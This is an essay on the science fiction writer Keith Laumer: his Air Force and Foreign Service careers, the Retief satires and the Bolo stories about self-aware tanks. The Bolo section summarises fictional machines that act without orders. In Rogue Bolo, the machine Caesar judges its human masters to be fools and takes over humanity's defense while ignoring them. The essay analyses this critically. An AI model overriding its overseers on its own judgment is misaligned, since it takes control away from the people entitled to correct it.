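# Keith Laumer: Air Force officer, diplomat and author of the Retief and Bolo stories

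## Who was Keith Laumer, and how did his three careers fit together?

John Keith Laumer (1925–1993) was an American science fiction writer, Air Force officer and diplomat. Most readers come to him through two series he began in 1960. One follows Jame Retief, a capable junior diplomat of the far future whose superiors are fools. The other is about the Bolos, giant tanks whose later models are self-aware. Laumer also wrote novels about parallel worlds, time travel and men who discover that they are more than human, along with a detective novel, television tie-ins and a manual on model aircraft. On the fan website *Keith Laumer*, Bartholomew counts roughly 63 novels and collections published in Laumer's lifetime, 26 of them in the 1960s.

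Laumer's admirers tend to praise the fast pace of his stories. An appreciation on the fan news site File 770 (2010) recalls the vivid military action of *The Glory Game*, a 1973 novel that sets one man against governments, but adds that exposition sometimes interrupts the action. In *Belated Reviews #30*, the reviewer Zweig ranks Laumer as a second-tier writer who produced nothing outstanding, though some of his work comes close and a good deal of it is solid storytelling. Zweig dates almost all the better work to the 1960s, and Laumer was still in the Air Force for the first half of that decade.

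### Army, Air Force, embassy, Air Force

Laumer came from Syracuse, New York, and grew up in St. Petersburg, Florida, and the Southwest. The critic John Clute writes in SF Encyclopedia's *Laumer, Keith* that Laumer served in the Army from 1943 to 1945. In other biographies, he served in the Army Air Forces, in Europe. Both are probably right, because the Army Air Forces were part of the Army until the Air Force became a separate service in 1947. Bartholomew writes that Laumer "returned to active duty" as an Air Force officer in 1953, which hints at earlier service in the Army Air Forces, though a fan biographer's wording is weak evidence. Bartholomew also places him at Indiana University in 1943–44, which overlaps with the Army dates, possibly because the Army was sending some recruits to college at the time.

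After the war he spent a year at Stockholm University (1948–49) and then studied architecture at the University of Illinois. The SF Encyclopedia dates his degree to 1952, while Bartholomew gives "1950 or 1952" and has him on the university's staff until 1953. Hachette's *Keith Laumer*, a publisher's biography, says he took two bachelor's degrees, in science and in architecture, which would explain both dates if he earned them two years apart. A first degree in 1950 would have been quick but possible, since he had already studied for a year at Indiana and a year in Stockholm.

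Laumer was an Air Force officer from 1953 to 1956 and then joined the Foreign Service, which sent him to the American embassy in Rangoon, then the capital of Burma. The Foreign Service is the career corps that staffs American embassies and consulates. It dates from the Rogers Act of 24 May 1924, according to the National Archives' *Records of the Foreign Service Posts of the Department of State*, and replaced separate diplomatic and consular services. Its officers still do the work of both, which includes dealing with the host government, reporting home on it, issuing visas and helping Americans in trouble. They are civilians under the State Department who hold ranks, transfer regularly and do a lot of paperwork.

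Laumer's job in Rangoon is less clear. Bartholomew calls him an Air Force attaché "for the US Foreign Service", while other accounts make him a vice consul. An air attaché is a serving officer whom the military assigns to an embassy to deal with the host country's air force, whereas a vice consul is a junior State Department official. Bartholomew's phrase mixes the two jobs. It also fits badly with Bartholomew's own chronology, in which Laumer left the Air Force for the Foreign Service and later went back. If he was a civilian in those years, he was more likely a vice consul. The post did exist, since ADST's *Burma Country Reader*, a collection of oral histories by American diplomats, lists Jerome Holloway as vice consul in Rangoon in 1947–49. But none of these biographies cites the Foreign Service List, the State Department's old printed directory of officers and their posts, so Laumer's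 title remains a good inference without an official record to support it.

In 1960 Laumer rejoined the Air Force as a captain, and he stayed until 1965.

### The stories begin before the service ends

Laumer began publishing both the Retief and Bolo stories about the time he returned to the Air Force, five years before he became a full-time writer. His first story, "Greylorn", appeared in *Amazing* in April 1959. Telltale Books' *Keith Laumer*, a bibliography, lists "Diplomat-at-Arms", the first Retief story, in January 1960 and "Combat Unit", the first Bolo story, in November 1960. According to Hachette, he returned to the Air Force in 1960 and began writing full time only in 1965. Short biographies usually put the government jobs first and the books second. Fancyclopedia's *Keith Laumer*, an entry in an encyclopedia of science fiction fandom, describes him as an Air Force officer and diplomat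 "prior to becoming a full-time writer", which is accurate only because it specifies "full-time".

Magazines went on sale before their cover dates, and editors bought stories months before that, so Laumer must have written "Diplomat-at-Arms" in 1959, while he was a diplomat or very soon after. "Combat Unit" appeared ten months later, and he may have written it before or after he returned to the Air Force. No biography gives the month he left the Foreign Service or the month he rejoined the Air Force, so the order of events can't be established more precisely.

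Captain Laumer's first novel, *Worlds of the Imperium*, began as a serial in *Fantastic* in February 1961. According to the dates Telltale Books gives, he published a Retief story every two months from September 1961 to November 1962, eight in all. By the end of 1965 he had eight books of fiction in print, including *A Plague of Demons*, two Retief collections and *Embassy*, a novel about American diplomats with no science fiction in it. He thus wrote most of his early satire on the diplomatic corps soon after leaving it, while serving as an Air Force officer.

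### Parallel worlds, time travel and hidden supermen

The SF Encyclopedia considers the Imperium novels the most interesting of Laumer's series. They are set on parallel Earths where history took different turns. On one of them, the American Revolution never happened, and the British Empire and Germany merged in 1900 to form the Imperium, which learned to travel between worlds. Attempts at the same invention destroyed many other Earths, leaving a wasteland that the Imperium's people call the Blight. In *Worlds of the Imperium*, the Imperium comes under attack from an Earth half ruined by a prolonged Second World War. It kidnaps Brion Bayard, an American diplomat from our world, to replace the enemy dictator, who is his exact double. Laumer drew on his own life here too. The Imperium is based in Stockholm, where he had studied, and Bayard has the job that Laumer had just left.

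Clute finds the series optimistic, with a no-nonsense faith that competent people can solve a problem once they understand it. Zweig calls the first book entertaining but unexceptional. He thinks the sequels, *The Other Side of Time* (1965) and *Assignment in Nowhere* (1968), make better use of the premise but tell their stories less well.

*Dinosaur Beach* (1971) has the best reputation of the novels outside the main series. Zweig and Bartholomew both rank it first among his books, and the blogger West, in *Remembering Keith Laumer*, ranks it first among his many time-travel stories. In the novel, the first time travelers carelessly made a mess of history. A second era made it worse despite taking great care, and a third made it worse again while trying to repair the damage. The hero, Ravel, belongs to the fourth era and has to clean up after the other three while fighting their agents,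 who each believe they know better.

Laumer treated the same idea more lightly in *The Great Time Machine Hoax* (1964) and in the Lafayette O'Leary books, slapstick adventures in parallel worlds that begin with *The Time Bender* (1966). *The Monitors* (1966) became a film in 1969, and the detective story *Deadfall* (1971) became the film *Peeper* in 1975. He also wrote tie-in novels for the television series *The Invaders* and *The Avengers*.

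The SF Encyclopedia describes a hero who recurs in Laumer's more serious books. He is usually a loner, often an orphan, and sometimes an amnesiac. He comes to suspect, correctly, that the world around him is a trap. His ordinary human competence, which has brought him mostly frustration, conceals far greater and at times godlike abilities. Once he knows this, he rises above normal people and often takes over their world from behind the scenes. In *A Trace of Memory* (1963), he turns out to be King Arthur, and the novel gives a rational explanation. Clute acknowledges that this is wish-fulfilment, but he admires how cleanly Laumer could do it and predicts that Laumer "will be best remembered" for these novels.

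This has not held up well as a forecast. Bowling Green State University's *Keith Laumer Papers*, the guide to one of his two archives, names the Bolos and Retief when summing up his reputation, and so do nearly all the short biographies. The claim has more support as a judgement of quality. West also thinks some of the best work lies outside the series, especially in the shorter pieces, and the writer at File 770 singles out the short story "Long Remembered Thunder" as "hauntingly mythic".

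The award nominations point the same way. Bartholomew lists six of them and no wins. Four were for the Nebula, on which professional science fiction writers vote:

- *A Plague of Demons* (novel, 1965)
- "Once There Was a Giant" (novelette, 1968)
- "The Day Before Forever" (novella, 1968)
- "In the Queue" (short story, 1970)

The other two were for the Hugo, which members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on: "In the Queue" again in 1971, and the novella "The Wonderful Secret" in 1978. None of the five works is a Retief or Bolo story, although *A Plague of Demons*, in which aliens build human minds into war machines, is closely related to the Bolo stories. Award voters seldom favor comic series and sequels, so Retief's absence from the list is less significant than it might seem. Still, Laumer's fellow writers evidently noticed his other work, which later readers have tended to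 forget.

### The stroke and the later books

Laumer had a stroke in 1971, while he was working on *The Ultimax Man*, and could not write for several years. Some accounts place the break in 1973 instead, and the SF Encyclopedia says that illness slowed his publishing after that year. The dates differ because books already on their way to publication kept appearing, with five more novels and collections in 1972 and *The Glory Game* in 1973. In August 1973 he apologised to the teenage Bartholomew for a late reply, explaining that letters had piled up since his illness. After *The Glory Game*, the encyclopedia lists collections but no new novel until *The Ultimax Man* in 1978.

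The first half of that book ran in *Analog* in 1977 as "The Wonderful Secret" and earned the following year's Hugo nomination, but the SF Encyclopedia ranks the complete novel among his significantly weak ones. His later work often returned to old material, and the archivists at Bowling Green State University describe much of it as "retreads" of stories from his heyday. *End as a Hero* (1985) expanded a story from 1963. *The Galaxy Builder* (1984) returned to Lafayette O'Leary twelve years after the previous book. *Zone Yellow* (1990), which Zweig calls Laumer's worst book, returned to the Imperium series after twenty-two years. New Retief titles kept coming until 1993, the year he died, and the encyclopedia sees the decline in those too.

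The stroke is the obvious cause of the weakness in Laumer's later work, and the gap in new novels shows that it almost certainly did great harm, but it may not explain everything. By 1971 Laumer had been writing Retief stories for eleven years, and Zweig, who enjoys the series, calls it a one-joke affair. Clute says the later work generally repeats earlier inspirations in a slacker form, and he doesn't tie this to Laumer's health. Laumer might have repeated himself even if he had stayed healthy, though probably with more energy.

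West describes Laumer's work as largely out of print. The best place to start is a set of omnibus volumes that Baen published in the 2000s, edited by the science fiction writer Eric Flint.

### Two archives

Laumer's papers are in two places. He gave the first group himself to Syracuse University, in the city where he was born. The university libraries' *Keith Laumer Papers* run to 12 linear feet and cover 1939 to 1969, with typescripts, sketches, photographs, boyhood writing and calendars. The letters date from 1945 to 1968, and the correspondents include Isaac Asimov, Harlan Ellison, Andre Norton and Frederik Pohl. The dates of the letters include his years in Rangoon, so a letterhead or an envelope might settle whether he was a vice consul. The calendars, for 1963 to 1967, cover his last years as an Air Force captain and his first as a full-time writer.

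The second group is larger and less orderly. Laumer's brother March, also a writer, transferred it to Bowling Green State University in Ohio in 1993 and 1994, just after Keith's death. It fills 27 cubic feet with material from 1941 to 1993, including manuscripts at various stages and letters between Keith and his brothers. Anyone tracing how the late books grew out of the early ones would have to start here. The archivists have done only minimal processing, and the inventory omits some of the boxes.

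## How did the Foreign Service become the Retief stories?

Jame Retief works for the Corps Diplomatique Terrestrienne (CDT), the diplomatic service of a future Earth, usually as a junior officer in an embassy on an alien planet. In the first story, "Diplomat-at-Arms", he is a gray-haired senior agent who rides into a city with a sword across his back to deal with a man who says he is its lost emperor. The story opens Laumer's *Retief!* (2002), an omnibus of the early stories.

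Although that story is not a comedy, it has one comic office scene, in which Retief's superior, Magnan, gives him his assignment. Magnan has to explain that the job is vital without letting Retief enjoy being trusted with it. He also complains that Retief won't accept "the traditional restraints of the Service". The rest of the series grew out of scenes like this one. Amazing Stories' *Scide Splitters* (2015) dates the change to 1961, when Retief moved to the magazine *If* and became a witty, freewheeling hero.

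### The recurring plot

Most of the later stories begin with a dispute on some planet, between settlers and natives or between two native factions. The ambassador cares about protocol and his next promotion, and gives orders that would make matters worse. A rival power is secretly helping one side. The rival is usually the Groaci, a race with five eyes on stalks and feeble, hissing voices, whom readers often see as a stand-in for the Soviet Union. Retief finds out, ignores his instructions and settles the dispute by a mix of bluffing, bargaining and fighting, and his superiors take the credit.

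"Aide Memoire", from July 1962, has all of this. Magnan is sponsoring a youth group on Fust, a planet of giant tortoise-like people. The group's leader, Slock, is a shipyard foreman, and the Groaci are supplying him with weapons for a battle cruiser. They also plan to blow up a ship with the rest of the group aboard and leave clues that will embarrass Earth's embassy. Retief catches the Groaci agent, and his Fustian friend Whonk offers to pull out the agent's eyes. Retief suggests a bargain in which Groaci surgeons will come to Fust and remove the heavy shells that make old age miserable there. Magnan hears of the offer but not the threat behind it, and wonders whether he has judged the Groaci too harshly. He then starts planning groups for senior citizens.

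Retief's superiors worry about their careers even in emergencies. In "The Governor of Glave" (1963), a revolutionary group warns an approaching diplomatic mission to stay away. Magnan asks to send a message so that headquarters will hold his old job. Ambassador Sternwheeler calls him an idiot, but only because Sternwheeler is thinking of his own first ambassadorship.

Laumer often opens a story with an extract from the CDT's official history, which gives a pompous and false account of the events to come. The one before "Courier" praises the "unflinching support" of a deputy assistant under-secretary. In a mock footnote in *Retief!*, Laumer cites a numbered CDT file for the phrase "maintenance of a state of tension short of actual conflict". The phrase suits the Corps, which would have no work if anyone solved the galaxy's problems.

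### A night's work in "Trick or Treaty"

Worlds of If (1965) ran "Trick or Treaty" as the lead story of its August issue. The story is set on Gaspierre, a neutral planet whose cabinet will vote the next day on a treaty with the Krultch, who look like small, bad-tempered centaurs. The treaty would turn Gaspierre into a fueling station for their war fleet. The Krultch have bribed some officials and parked a battleship at the spaceport, and a mob is carrying signs that read TERRY GO HOME ("Terry" is slang for a human). When a hotelkeeper asks whether Earth could have a squadron stand by, Retief answers that headquarters is afraid the Krultch would interpret this as a warlike gesture. The hotelkeeper replies that of course they would, because a warlike gesture is the one thing they understand.

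The local police then confine the embassy's staff to their rooms. Ambassador Sheepshorn has agreed to this, calls it protective custody, and trusts a minister's promise that the cabinet will hear him before it decides. Retief climbs down the building on a torn-up blanket and breaks in through Sheepshorn's window to warn him that the Krultch will probably send them all to the ice mines. "A great pity," says Sheepshorn, who is only nine months from retirement. Retief is also in trouble for assaulting a policeman, so the ambassador advises him to surrender and promises to put in a good word.

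Retief gets help from a stranded circus troupe that Sheepshorn had refused to assist. An acrobat climbs the battleship's hull, slips through an open hatch and lets the others in. When three armed sailors catch them, a conjuror does card tricks until Retief and the troupe's strongman are close enough to hit the sailors. The captain corners Retief in the control room, but a three-foot-tall performer named Wee Willie appears at a ventilator behind him, and Retief grabs the captain's gun. The Krultch copied the ship from an old human design, so Retief knows which levers close the emergency bulkheads and uses them to lock up the crew of three hundred.

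Retief still has to frighten the captain into giving up the treaty, so he lies. He says that humans love fighting and only pretend to be helpless because "an apparently defenseless nincompoop" brings troublemakers into the open, giving Earth someone to test its new planet-wrecking weapons on. Meanwhile, witnesses to the troupe's stunts keep calling in reports of flames and giant white birds, and the captain comes to believe that humans can change shape. The story's best joke is that Retief has passed off the embassy's real weakness as a cunning strategy.

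By morning the Krultch have announced that they prefer folk dancing to war, and the cabinet has approved a friendship treaty with Earth. Ambassador Sheepshorn believes that his own negotiating did it, and he leaves to write a report that he says will become "a classic study of Terran diplomatic subtlety". Retief does not correct him, because he has offered the captain a private settlement that will stay out of the history books, and Sheepshorn's sincere but false report will help keep it secret.

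Laumer's Sheepshorn lacks nerve, but he isn't wicked or even completely stupid. He asks sternly whether Retief is suggesting that he let the police break the law without protesting, and then his gaze wilts because he knows he did. Nothing in his profession would reward him for showing nerve, since headquarters wants to avoid giving offense and will learn of events from his own report. His taste is official too. He had imagined readings from the *Congressional Record* for the cultural program under the new treaty, but Retief has already booked the circus for six months.

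### Iniquitous memories

Laumer plausibly based all this on his own career, but there is little direct evidence. The best evidence is a remark he made to Paul Walker in the magazine *Luna Monthly* in February 1973: "I had no shortage of iniquitous memories of the Foreign Service." The remark comes second-hand from Bartholomew, who quotes it without Walker's question or the rest of the answer. "Iniquitous" means wicked, which is stronger than the bumbling in most of the stories, though Laumer may have picked the word because it was funny. The remark shows that he had bad memories to use, but it doesn't connect any character or plot to a real person or event. He also told Walker that the name Retief came from his subconscious.

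*Embassy*, his novel about American diplomats, came out in 1965, the same year as "Trick or Treaty" and the second Retief collection. Laumer evidently thought embassy life could carry a realistic novel, so the CDT was probably more to him than a convenient setting for space adventures. But *Embassy* is also fiction, so it isn't proof of what happened in Rangoon.

ADST's oral histories give some idea of what the embassy there was like. Jerome Holloway, the vice consul in 1947–49, did the administrative, commercial and consular work, and described his job as "almost anything". His ambassador, J. Klahr Huddle, was away for his first thirteen months, working on the Kashmir dispute. Edwin Martin arrived in 1950 and about three weeks later was briefly in charge of the embassy, because there was no ambassador and the acting head had gone to a conference. Retief, too, often has far more responsibility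 than his rank suggests.

Holloway and Martin both left several years before Laumer arrived, and the embassy may have changed a good deal by then. Laumer is not in the collection, but it includes Arthur Hummel, Cliff Forster and Morton Smith, who all did information or public affairs work in Rangoon in the late 1950s. Their interviews are the most likely to mention him, though even a matching anecdote would not prove that he based a character on anyone.

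Burma also broadly resembles Gaspierre, since it was a newly independent country that distrusted foreigners and was trying to stay neutral. One of Laumer's alien policemen talks of getting "the rickshaw before the coolie". Another speaks to Retief in pidgin, and Retief answers him fluently in the local dialect. Holloway complained that when the colonial empires broke up, the Foreign Service had nobody who knew the languages or cultures of the new countries. Laumer may have been mocking that failure, but he could have learned of it at many American embassies in Asia.

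### Was it the old guard against the pragmatists?

Some accounts say the stories reflect a conflict between an "old guard" of diplomats and a newer, more practical generation that included Laumer. Their usual source is David Drake's preface to Laumer's omnibus. Drake, a military science fiction writer, writes that reorganizations before and after the Second World War had left several kinds of diplomat working together uncomfortably. He says the older, grander ones knew least about the modern world and scorned pragmatists like Laumer, who had come from the Air Force.

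Drake's account deserves some weight because he based the preface closely on an essay he wrote for Laumer in 1990, which Laumer probably read. Drake also calls Laumer a vice consul, which strengthens the case that this was his title. The reorganizations were real. The Rogers Act came before the war, and Congress overhauled the service again in 1946. But Drake doesn't say how he knows about the scorn, and he gets at least one fact wrong. He writes that the Secretary-General of the United Nations was Burmese at the time, but U Thant didn't take that office until 1961, when Laumer was back in the Air Force.

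The Rangoon interviews support Drake's picture only in part. Huddle was a veteran of the consular service, and Holloway thought him very astute. When the Burmese withdrew permission for a National Geographic expedition to photograph an eclipse, apparently because they suspected the CIA, Huddle invited people from Rangoon University to lunch and turned the trip into a joint expedition with the university. The Burmese agreed to it. Retief might have solved the problem in a similar way, though with some violence. But practical experience could also backfire. The State Department had staffed the embassy with people who knew Burma, including a former missionary teacher and a missionary's widow. Holloway called the result "a disaster", because Burma's young leaders associated these people with the colonial order.

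The stories also fit the theory badly. Sheepshorn is old guard, but Sternwheeler is new to his job as ambassador. In Laumer's *The Madman from Earth* (1962), Retief's own assistant insists on protocol and refuses to let him decline an invitation to an evening of "interpretive grimacing". In "Diplomat-at-Arms", Retief is himself an old man, and he is the one with a feeling for swords, horses and codes of honor. Laumer divides his diplomats by whether they care more about the problem or about their own position, and age has little to do with it. The stories aren't about the quarrel that Drake describes, though it may well have made Laumer angry enough to start writing.

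### One joke for thirty years

Critics noticed the repetition early. Algis Budrys, reviewing *Galactic Diplomat* in the February 1966 *Galaxy*, said he had thoroughly enjoyed the book but could not tell one story from the next. Eric Flint, who edited the omnibus, writes in its afterword that the Retief stories are "by no means the best things Laumer ever wrote". He finds more humor in "In the Queue", a short and much grimmer story, than in all the Retief stories together.

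The *Amazing Stories* reviewer says that Laumer saw enough incompetence and corruption in the Foreign Service to fill forty stories and seven novels. But he was in the service for about four years at most and wrote about Retief for more than thirty, so some repetition was inevitable. The late books are also weaker in other ways, probably in part because of Laumer's stroke. Bartholomew, who gave up on Laumer's books in the late 1970s, recalls reading that the later Retief stories have a nastier edge.

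Theodore Sturgeon made a more serious complaint in *Galaxy* in January 1972. He found nothing admirable or amusing in Retief's lies and double-dealing, and thought Laumer treated one alien race after another with the cheerful callousness of a racist. This is too harsh on "Aide Memoire", where Whonk is braver and more sensible than any of the human diplomats except Retief. But the story also shows what Sturgeon disliked, because its happy ending depends on killing a prisoner. Whonk puts the villain, Slock, aboard a ship full of explosives and sends it toward the Groaci home planet, where the wreckage will arrive as meteors. Retief objects briefly, decides Whonk is too big to stop, and later jokes that the debris will encourage the Groaci to stay away.

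The violence also weakens the satire because Retief's unauthorized adventures always work. Laumer is persuasive about the harm that timid and self-serving diplomats can do, but he rarely considers that a bold one might do harm too. In Burma, the United States helped two divisions of Chinese Nationalist troops that had retreated there after losing to the Communists. Holloway called this "direct meddling", and the Burmese responded by refusing further American aid. An officer who seized a foreign warship could do far more damage.

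As a satire of institutions, though, the series has held up well. The blogger Steve (2017), in *SF Stories I'm Reading*, went back to the 1970 story "Ballots and Bandits" and laughed out loud more than once. In the story, the Groaci have just left the planet Oberon, whose peoples are about to hold their first free elections. Earth's ambassador thinks Earth should have a say in the result. The Oberonians take phrases like "election battle" and "war chest" literally, and Retief, only a second secretary, teaches them to kiss babies and sit on fences. Laumer is mocking American politics and the habit of managing other countries' elections, as well as the ambassador. One commenter on Steve's review had particularly enjoyed the stories while working for the State Department, and called them "Foggy Bottom in space", after the Washington neighborhood where the department has its headquarters.

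## What happens in the Bolo stories, and what keeps the machines loyal?

Laumer published only eight stories featuring Bolos, between 1960 and 1986, and most are much grimmer than the Retief series. In his *Introduction* to a 2010 collection of Bolo fiction, the novelist David Weber compares Retief to a trickster god and the Bolos to Thor. He writes that Retief usually gets the girl and strolls off with a martini, while Bolos tend to die.

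The early Bolos need a crew or follow simple programs, while the self-aware ones serve under human officers in a unit called the Dinochrome Brigade. Each model has a Mark number, and a Mark XXX is later and more capable than a Mark II. Baen advertised Laumer's *The Compleat Bolo* (1990), an omnibus of the stories, with the old military question of whether you can trust your servants not to turn on you. Laumer's Bolos almost never do turn. Things go wrong because a loyal machine is mistaken about who the enemy is, or because the people it serves are fools or crooks.

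### A prisoner wakes

The first story, Laumer's *Combat Unit* (1960), never uses the word Bolo. The narrator is a Mark XXXI Combat Unit that has obeyed an order to enter a metal-walled room, where mechanical arms start reaching for it. Someone has stripped its guns and disconnected most of its memory. It checks its records and finds that the order did not come from its commander. When a voice tells it to stay still, it heats the speaker cable until the creature at the microphone yells.

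The machine's captors are the enemy in an old interstellar war and have been using the Brigade's machines for demolition work. One of them wanted to learn from its brain and thought he had cut out enough of it to leave "a docile slave". They try to disable the machine with an electrified mesh, which only recharges it. The machine then tampers with their nuclear power pile, and the explosion blows the room apart. All this takes just under two minutes.

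It wakes the other machines of its brigade, which are rusting nearby, and leads them to a domed settlement with a power station, where it sends a distress call. The humans who answer explain that three hundred years have passed. Every other brigade is gone, and both sides have sunk to a preatomic level of technology and fought each other to a standstill. A new acting commander orders the machines to hold their position. The narrator calculates that relief will take 47 years to arrive and is content to spend the time playing music and thinking about the nature of death.

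In Laumer's telling, the machine's loyalty comes from its "personality center", which holds the basic data that make it a self. These data begin with light, sound and color, followed by "The voice of my Commander. Loyalty. Obedience. Comradeship", and then pride in its work and fear of oblivion. Its builders have reinforced these traits with a brigade anthem and with battle honors that it welds to its own turret. The machine is obedient and misses its commander's voice, but it doesn't wait for permission in an emergency. In a remembered battle it fires first and trusts the commander to understand, and it takes command of the brigade on the same reasoning.

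The arrangement has weaknesses. The enemy got the machine into the room by sending an order through its damaged command circuits. The new commander identifies himself with a recorded code that the machine is programmed to accept, so anyone with a copy could presumably do the same. The machine also attacks the dome without a human order, having chosen it as "an Enemy population concentration", and its brigade breaks in unopposed. The night outside is cold enough to frost the machine's sensors, and Laumer doesn't mention what happens to the inhabitants.

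### Tanks that obey whoever has the controls

The name Bolo first appeared in "Courier", which *If* printed in September 1961 as "The Frozen Planet". Weber thinks Laumer simply needed a name for a fearsome armored vehicle, liked the one he came up with, and later applied it to the machines of "Combat Unit". In "Courier", Retief is on his way to warn the colonists of Jorgenson's World about an alien invasion. The aliens' allies send an antique Bolo after him, and he and his companion disable it by interfering with its controls, according to the story-by-story survey *Bolos*. *Who Guards the Guards?*, a 2016 review of the omnibus by the retired reserve officer Alan Brown, calls "Courier" a good Retief story but almost irrelevant to the collection.

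The early Bolos play a much larger part in Laumer's *The Night of the Trolls* (1963). A man named Jackson wakes from suspended animation at a ruined aerospace base, and an unmanned Mark II on automated sentry duty comes after him because he has no electronic pass. He sets his suit to hide his body heat, lights a scrap of paper and lets the wind carry it away. The Mark II blasts the paper. When armed men drive up to the fence, it takes aim and tries to fire at them twice, but its guns are empty, and it rumbles off as if it had done its job.

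The Mark II still follows its builders' order to attack people without passes, decades after the last person who could issue a pass has gone. The magazine introduced the story as being about a machine that "had forgotten it had friends", which overstates the Mark II's intelligence.

The men outside work for a warlord called the Baron, who is revealed to be Mallon, a former colleague of Jackson's, now eighty years older. He wants Jackson's help in controlling the Mark II and a Mark III that guards a starship full of sleeping travelers. According to *Bolos*, Jackson eventually takes the older machine and lures Mallon, in the newer one, into an empty missile silo. Neither tank forms any opinion about the conflict. Laumer later padded the story into a novel, *The Stars Must Wait* (1990), with a weaker ending.

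### Human brains in alien tanks

War machines do turn on their masters in *A Plague of Demons*, which *If* serialized in late 1964 as "The Hounds of Hell". Its hero, John Bravais, discovers aliens on Earth and undergoes surgery that turns him into a formidable fighter. The aliens catch him after a long chase. They have been taking Earth's best fighting men for centuries and building their brains into giant tanks for an interstellar war. Bravais wakes up as one of these tanks, recovers his will and leads the others in revolt. The SF Encyclopedia calls this probably the best of Laumer's novels outside the series.

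Weber finds strong echoes of "Combat Unit" in the awakening scene, but the loyalties are opposite. The aliens took men who already cared about something else and tried to suppress that, while the Bolos' builders created a mind that cared about the Brigade. Laumer evidently thought only the first was slavery. The machine in "Combat Unit" calls its years of demolition work slavery but never says that of its military service, though it had no more choice about that.

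### "The Last Command"

Brown thinks "The Last Command", from the January 1967 issue of *Analog*, is perhaps the best Bolo story. Laumer tells it partly in the voice of a Bolo and partly through scenes among the humans trying to stop it.

More than seventy years have passed since a great war left the Bolo badly damaged and dangerously radioactive. Repairs would have cost too much, so its own side switched it off and left it deep underground. Then engineers start building a spaceport on the site, and the noise and shaking wake it up. The Bolo is disoriented and doesn't know that the war is over, and nobody has canceled its last order, which was to attack the enemy. It mistakes a nearby city for an enemy fortress and sets out to destroy it.

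The engineers can't stop the Bolo. James Sanders, an old soldier living a dreary retirement, goes out to meet it because it may listen to him. He knows the radiation will kill him. He reaches the machine, the city survives, and he gets one last ride.

Each step the Bolo takes is reasonable if the previous one is. A soldier who has orders to attack and believes an enemy fortress is ahead ought to attack it. The city would be safer if the Bolo were less obedient, less brave or more concerned about its damaged hull. It only needs to hear that the war is over from someone it trusts. The engineers can't convince it, but Sanders can because he is a fellow soldier, so the Bolo's loyalty endangers the city but also makes the rescue possible.

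"Combat Unit" begins in almost the same way as "The Last Command". A damaged machine wakes in a strange place, with its information centuries out of date, and decides that it is among enemies. It happens to be right, and the story ends happily for its side. The Bolo in "The Last Command" follows much the same reasoning but is wrong, and it could not have discovered the mistake from anything in its own mind.

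*Bolos* calls this machine Denny, but Weber gives that name to the one in "Field Test". Weber is probably right, since he has written Bolo stories himself, and especially since *Bolos* also gives the wrong Mark numbers for "Combat Unit" and "The Night of the Trolls".

### The town mascot and the first thinking tank

In "A Relic of War" (1969), an old Mark XXV named Bobby sits on a town green like the retired tanks and guns outside many American town halls. He is a little slow, and the townspeople enjoy talking to him. When Crewe arrives to disable him for the Concordiat, the human government, the townspeople claim Bobby as salvage and refuse to give him up. But Crewe's visit rouses an enemy that has lain in the old battlefield since the war. Bobby fights it and saves the town, and Crewe then shuts him down.

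Bobby accepts this calmly. Weber is struck by who makes the final decision and calls it a betrayal, while Brown writes that everyone's viewpoint has changed by the end. Presumably the townspeople no longer want their mascot on the green now that they have seen him fight, even though he is loyal and has done nothing wrong. Weber adds that human officers in the stories often think of destroying an old Bolo as murder, but the Bolos never forget that they are machines.

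"Field Test" (1976) is about the first self-aware Bolo, a Mark XX with the code DNE, or Denny. Laumer tells the story in memos, letters and scraps of conversation. The forces of the People's Republic are advancing on a city, and the Concordiat's commanders send out the untested machine in desperation. They expect it to retreat under nuclear bombardment to save itself. Denny advances instead, breaks the enemy line and drives the attackers back. When the project manager asks the dying machine why it didn't withdraw, it answers, "For the honor of the regiment."

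The answer is odd for a new machine in its first battle. Denny must have got the idea of honor from its makers, who evidently expected its instinct for survival to be stronger. Brown calls the outcome a triumph of military virtues over common sense. It is also lucky, because the commanders sent a very powerful weapon into battle without knowing how it would behave, and they misjudged it in a way that happened to help them.

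### The Bolo that knows best

*Rogue Bolo* (1986) is a short, farcical novel told in letters, notes and transcripts. Brown finds that it sometimes reads like a detailed outline. An empire that rules a future Earth builds a huge Mark XXX, code CSR, which everyone calls Caesar. Caesar is nearly all-powerful and much cleverer than the people in charge. It soon decides that it can't trust them and takes over the defense of humanity against an alien race, ignoring them where necessary. Brown writes that Caesar never stops working for the good of its creators, although Baen's advertisement described a Bolo with a war plan "that doesn't take humanity into account".

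Caesar's loyalty differs from that of the machine in "Combat Unit", which acts alone because it can't reach its commander and is relieved when someone finally answers. Caesar can reach its masters but thinks they are idiots. Laumer ensures that Caesar is right by giving it almost unlimited abilities and surrounding it with fools. If Caesar were ever wrong, though, it would be far more dangerous than the Bolo in "The Last Command", because it wouldn't stop for someone like Sanders.

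The same volume includes "Final Mission", a more traditional story. A boy nicknamed Dub and his friend sneak into a shed that serves as a remote town's war museum and accidentally switch on a Bolo named Johnny. Dub becomes its commander just as the Deng, spider-like aliens, break a peace treaty and invade. The town's officials care mostly about money, and its militia is useless. A local drunk turns out to be General Henry, a war hero who fell from favor when he refused to burn out the Bolos' reactors after an earlier war. Johnny beats the Deng and, unusually for a Bolo, gets honors, time with the boy and a chance to finish translating *Gilgamesh*.

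### Dates and models that don't agree

Laumer never worked out a consistent history for the Bolos. In "The Night of the Trolls", Jackson's car is a brand-new 1979 Pontiac, so the Mark II was in service by about 1979. A Goodreads description of the 1976 story collection dates the first Bolos to the 1980s, and Laumer's mock history in that collection puts the Mark I around 2000. The Mark II in "The Night of the Trolls" is as big as a freighter, while the Bolo in "Courier", set much later, weighs fifty tons. In "Field Test", Denny is the first self-aware Bolo. In *Rogue Bolo*, the first self-directed one is Caesar, ten models later, although Bobby, a Mark XXV, is plainly self-aware too.

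Weber, who collected several of these contradictions, forgives them because the stories are so good. Brown suspects that Laumer cared about each story and its idea and never kept a timeline. The omnibus arranges most of the stories by Mark number, which makes them look more like a planned history than they are. "Combat Unit", the first one Laumer wrote, comes after "Field Test", which he published sixteen years later.

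### Virtues in place of Asimov's laws

Isaac Asimov's fictional robots follow three laws. A robot must not injure a human or allow one to come to harm. It must obey humans unless that would break the first law, and protect itself unless that would break either of the other two. Brown points out that such laws would be absurd in a weapon. Laumer's machines have honor, camaraderie, bravery and dedication instead. Brown takes the results as a warning that it is dangerous to give machines power over life and death, and that humans don't handle that power well either.

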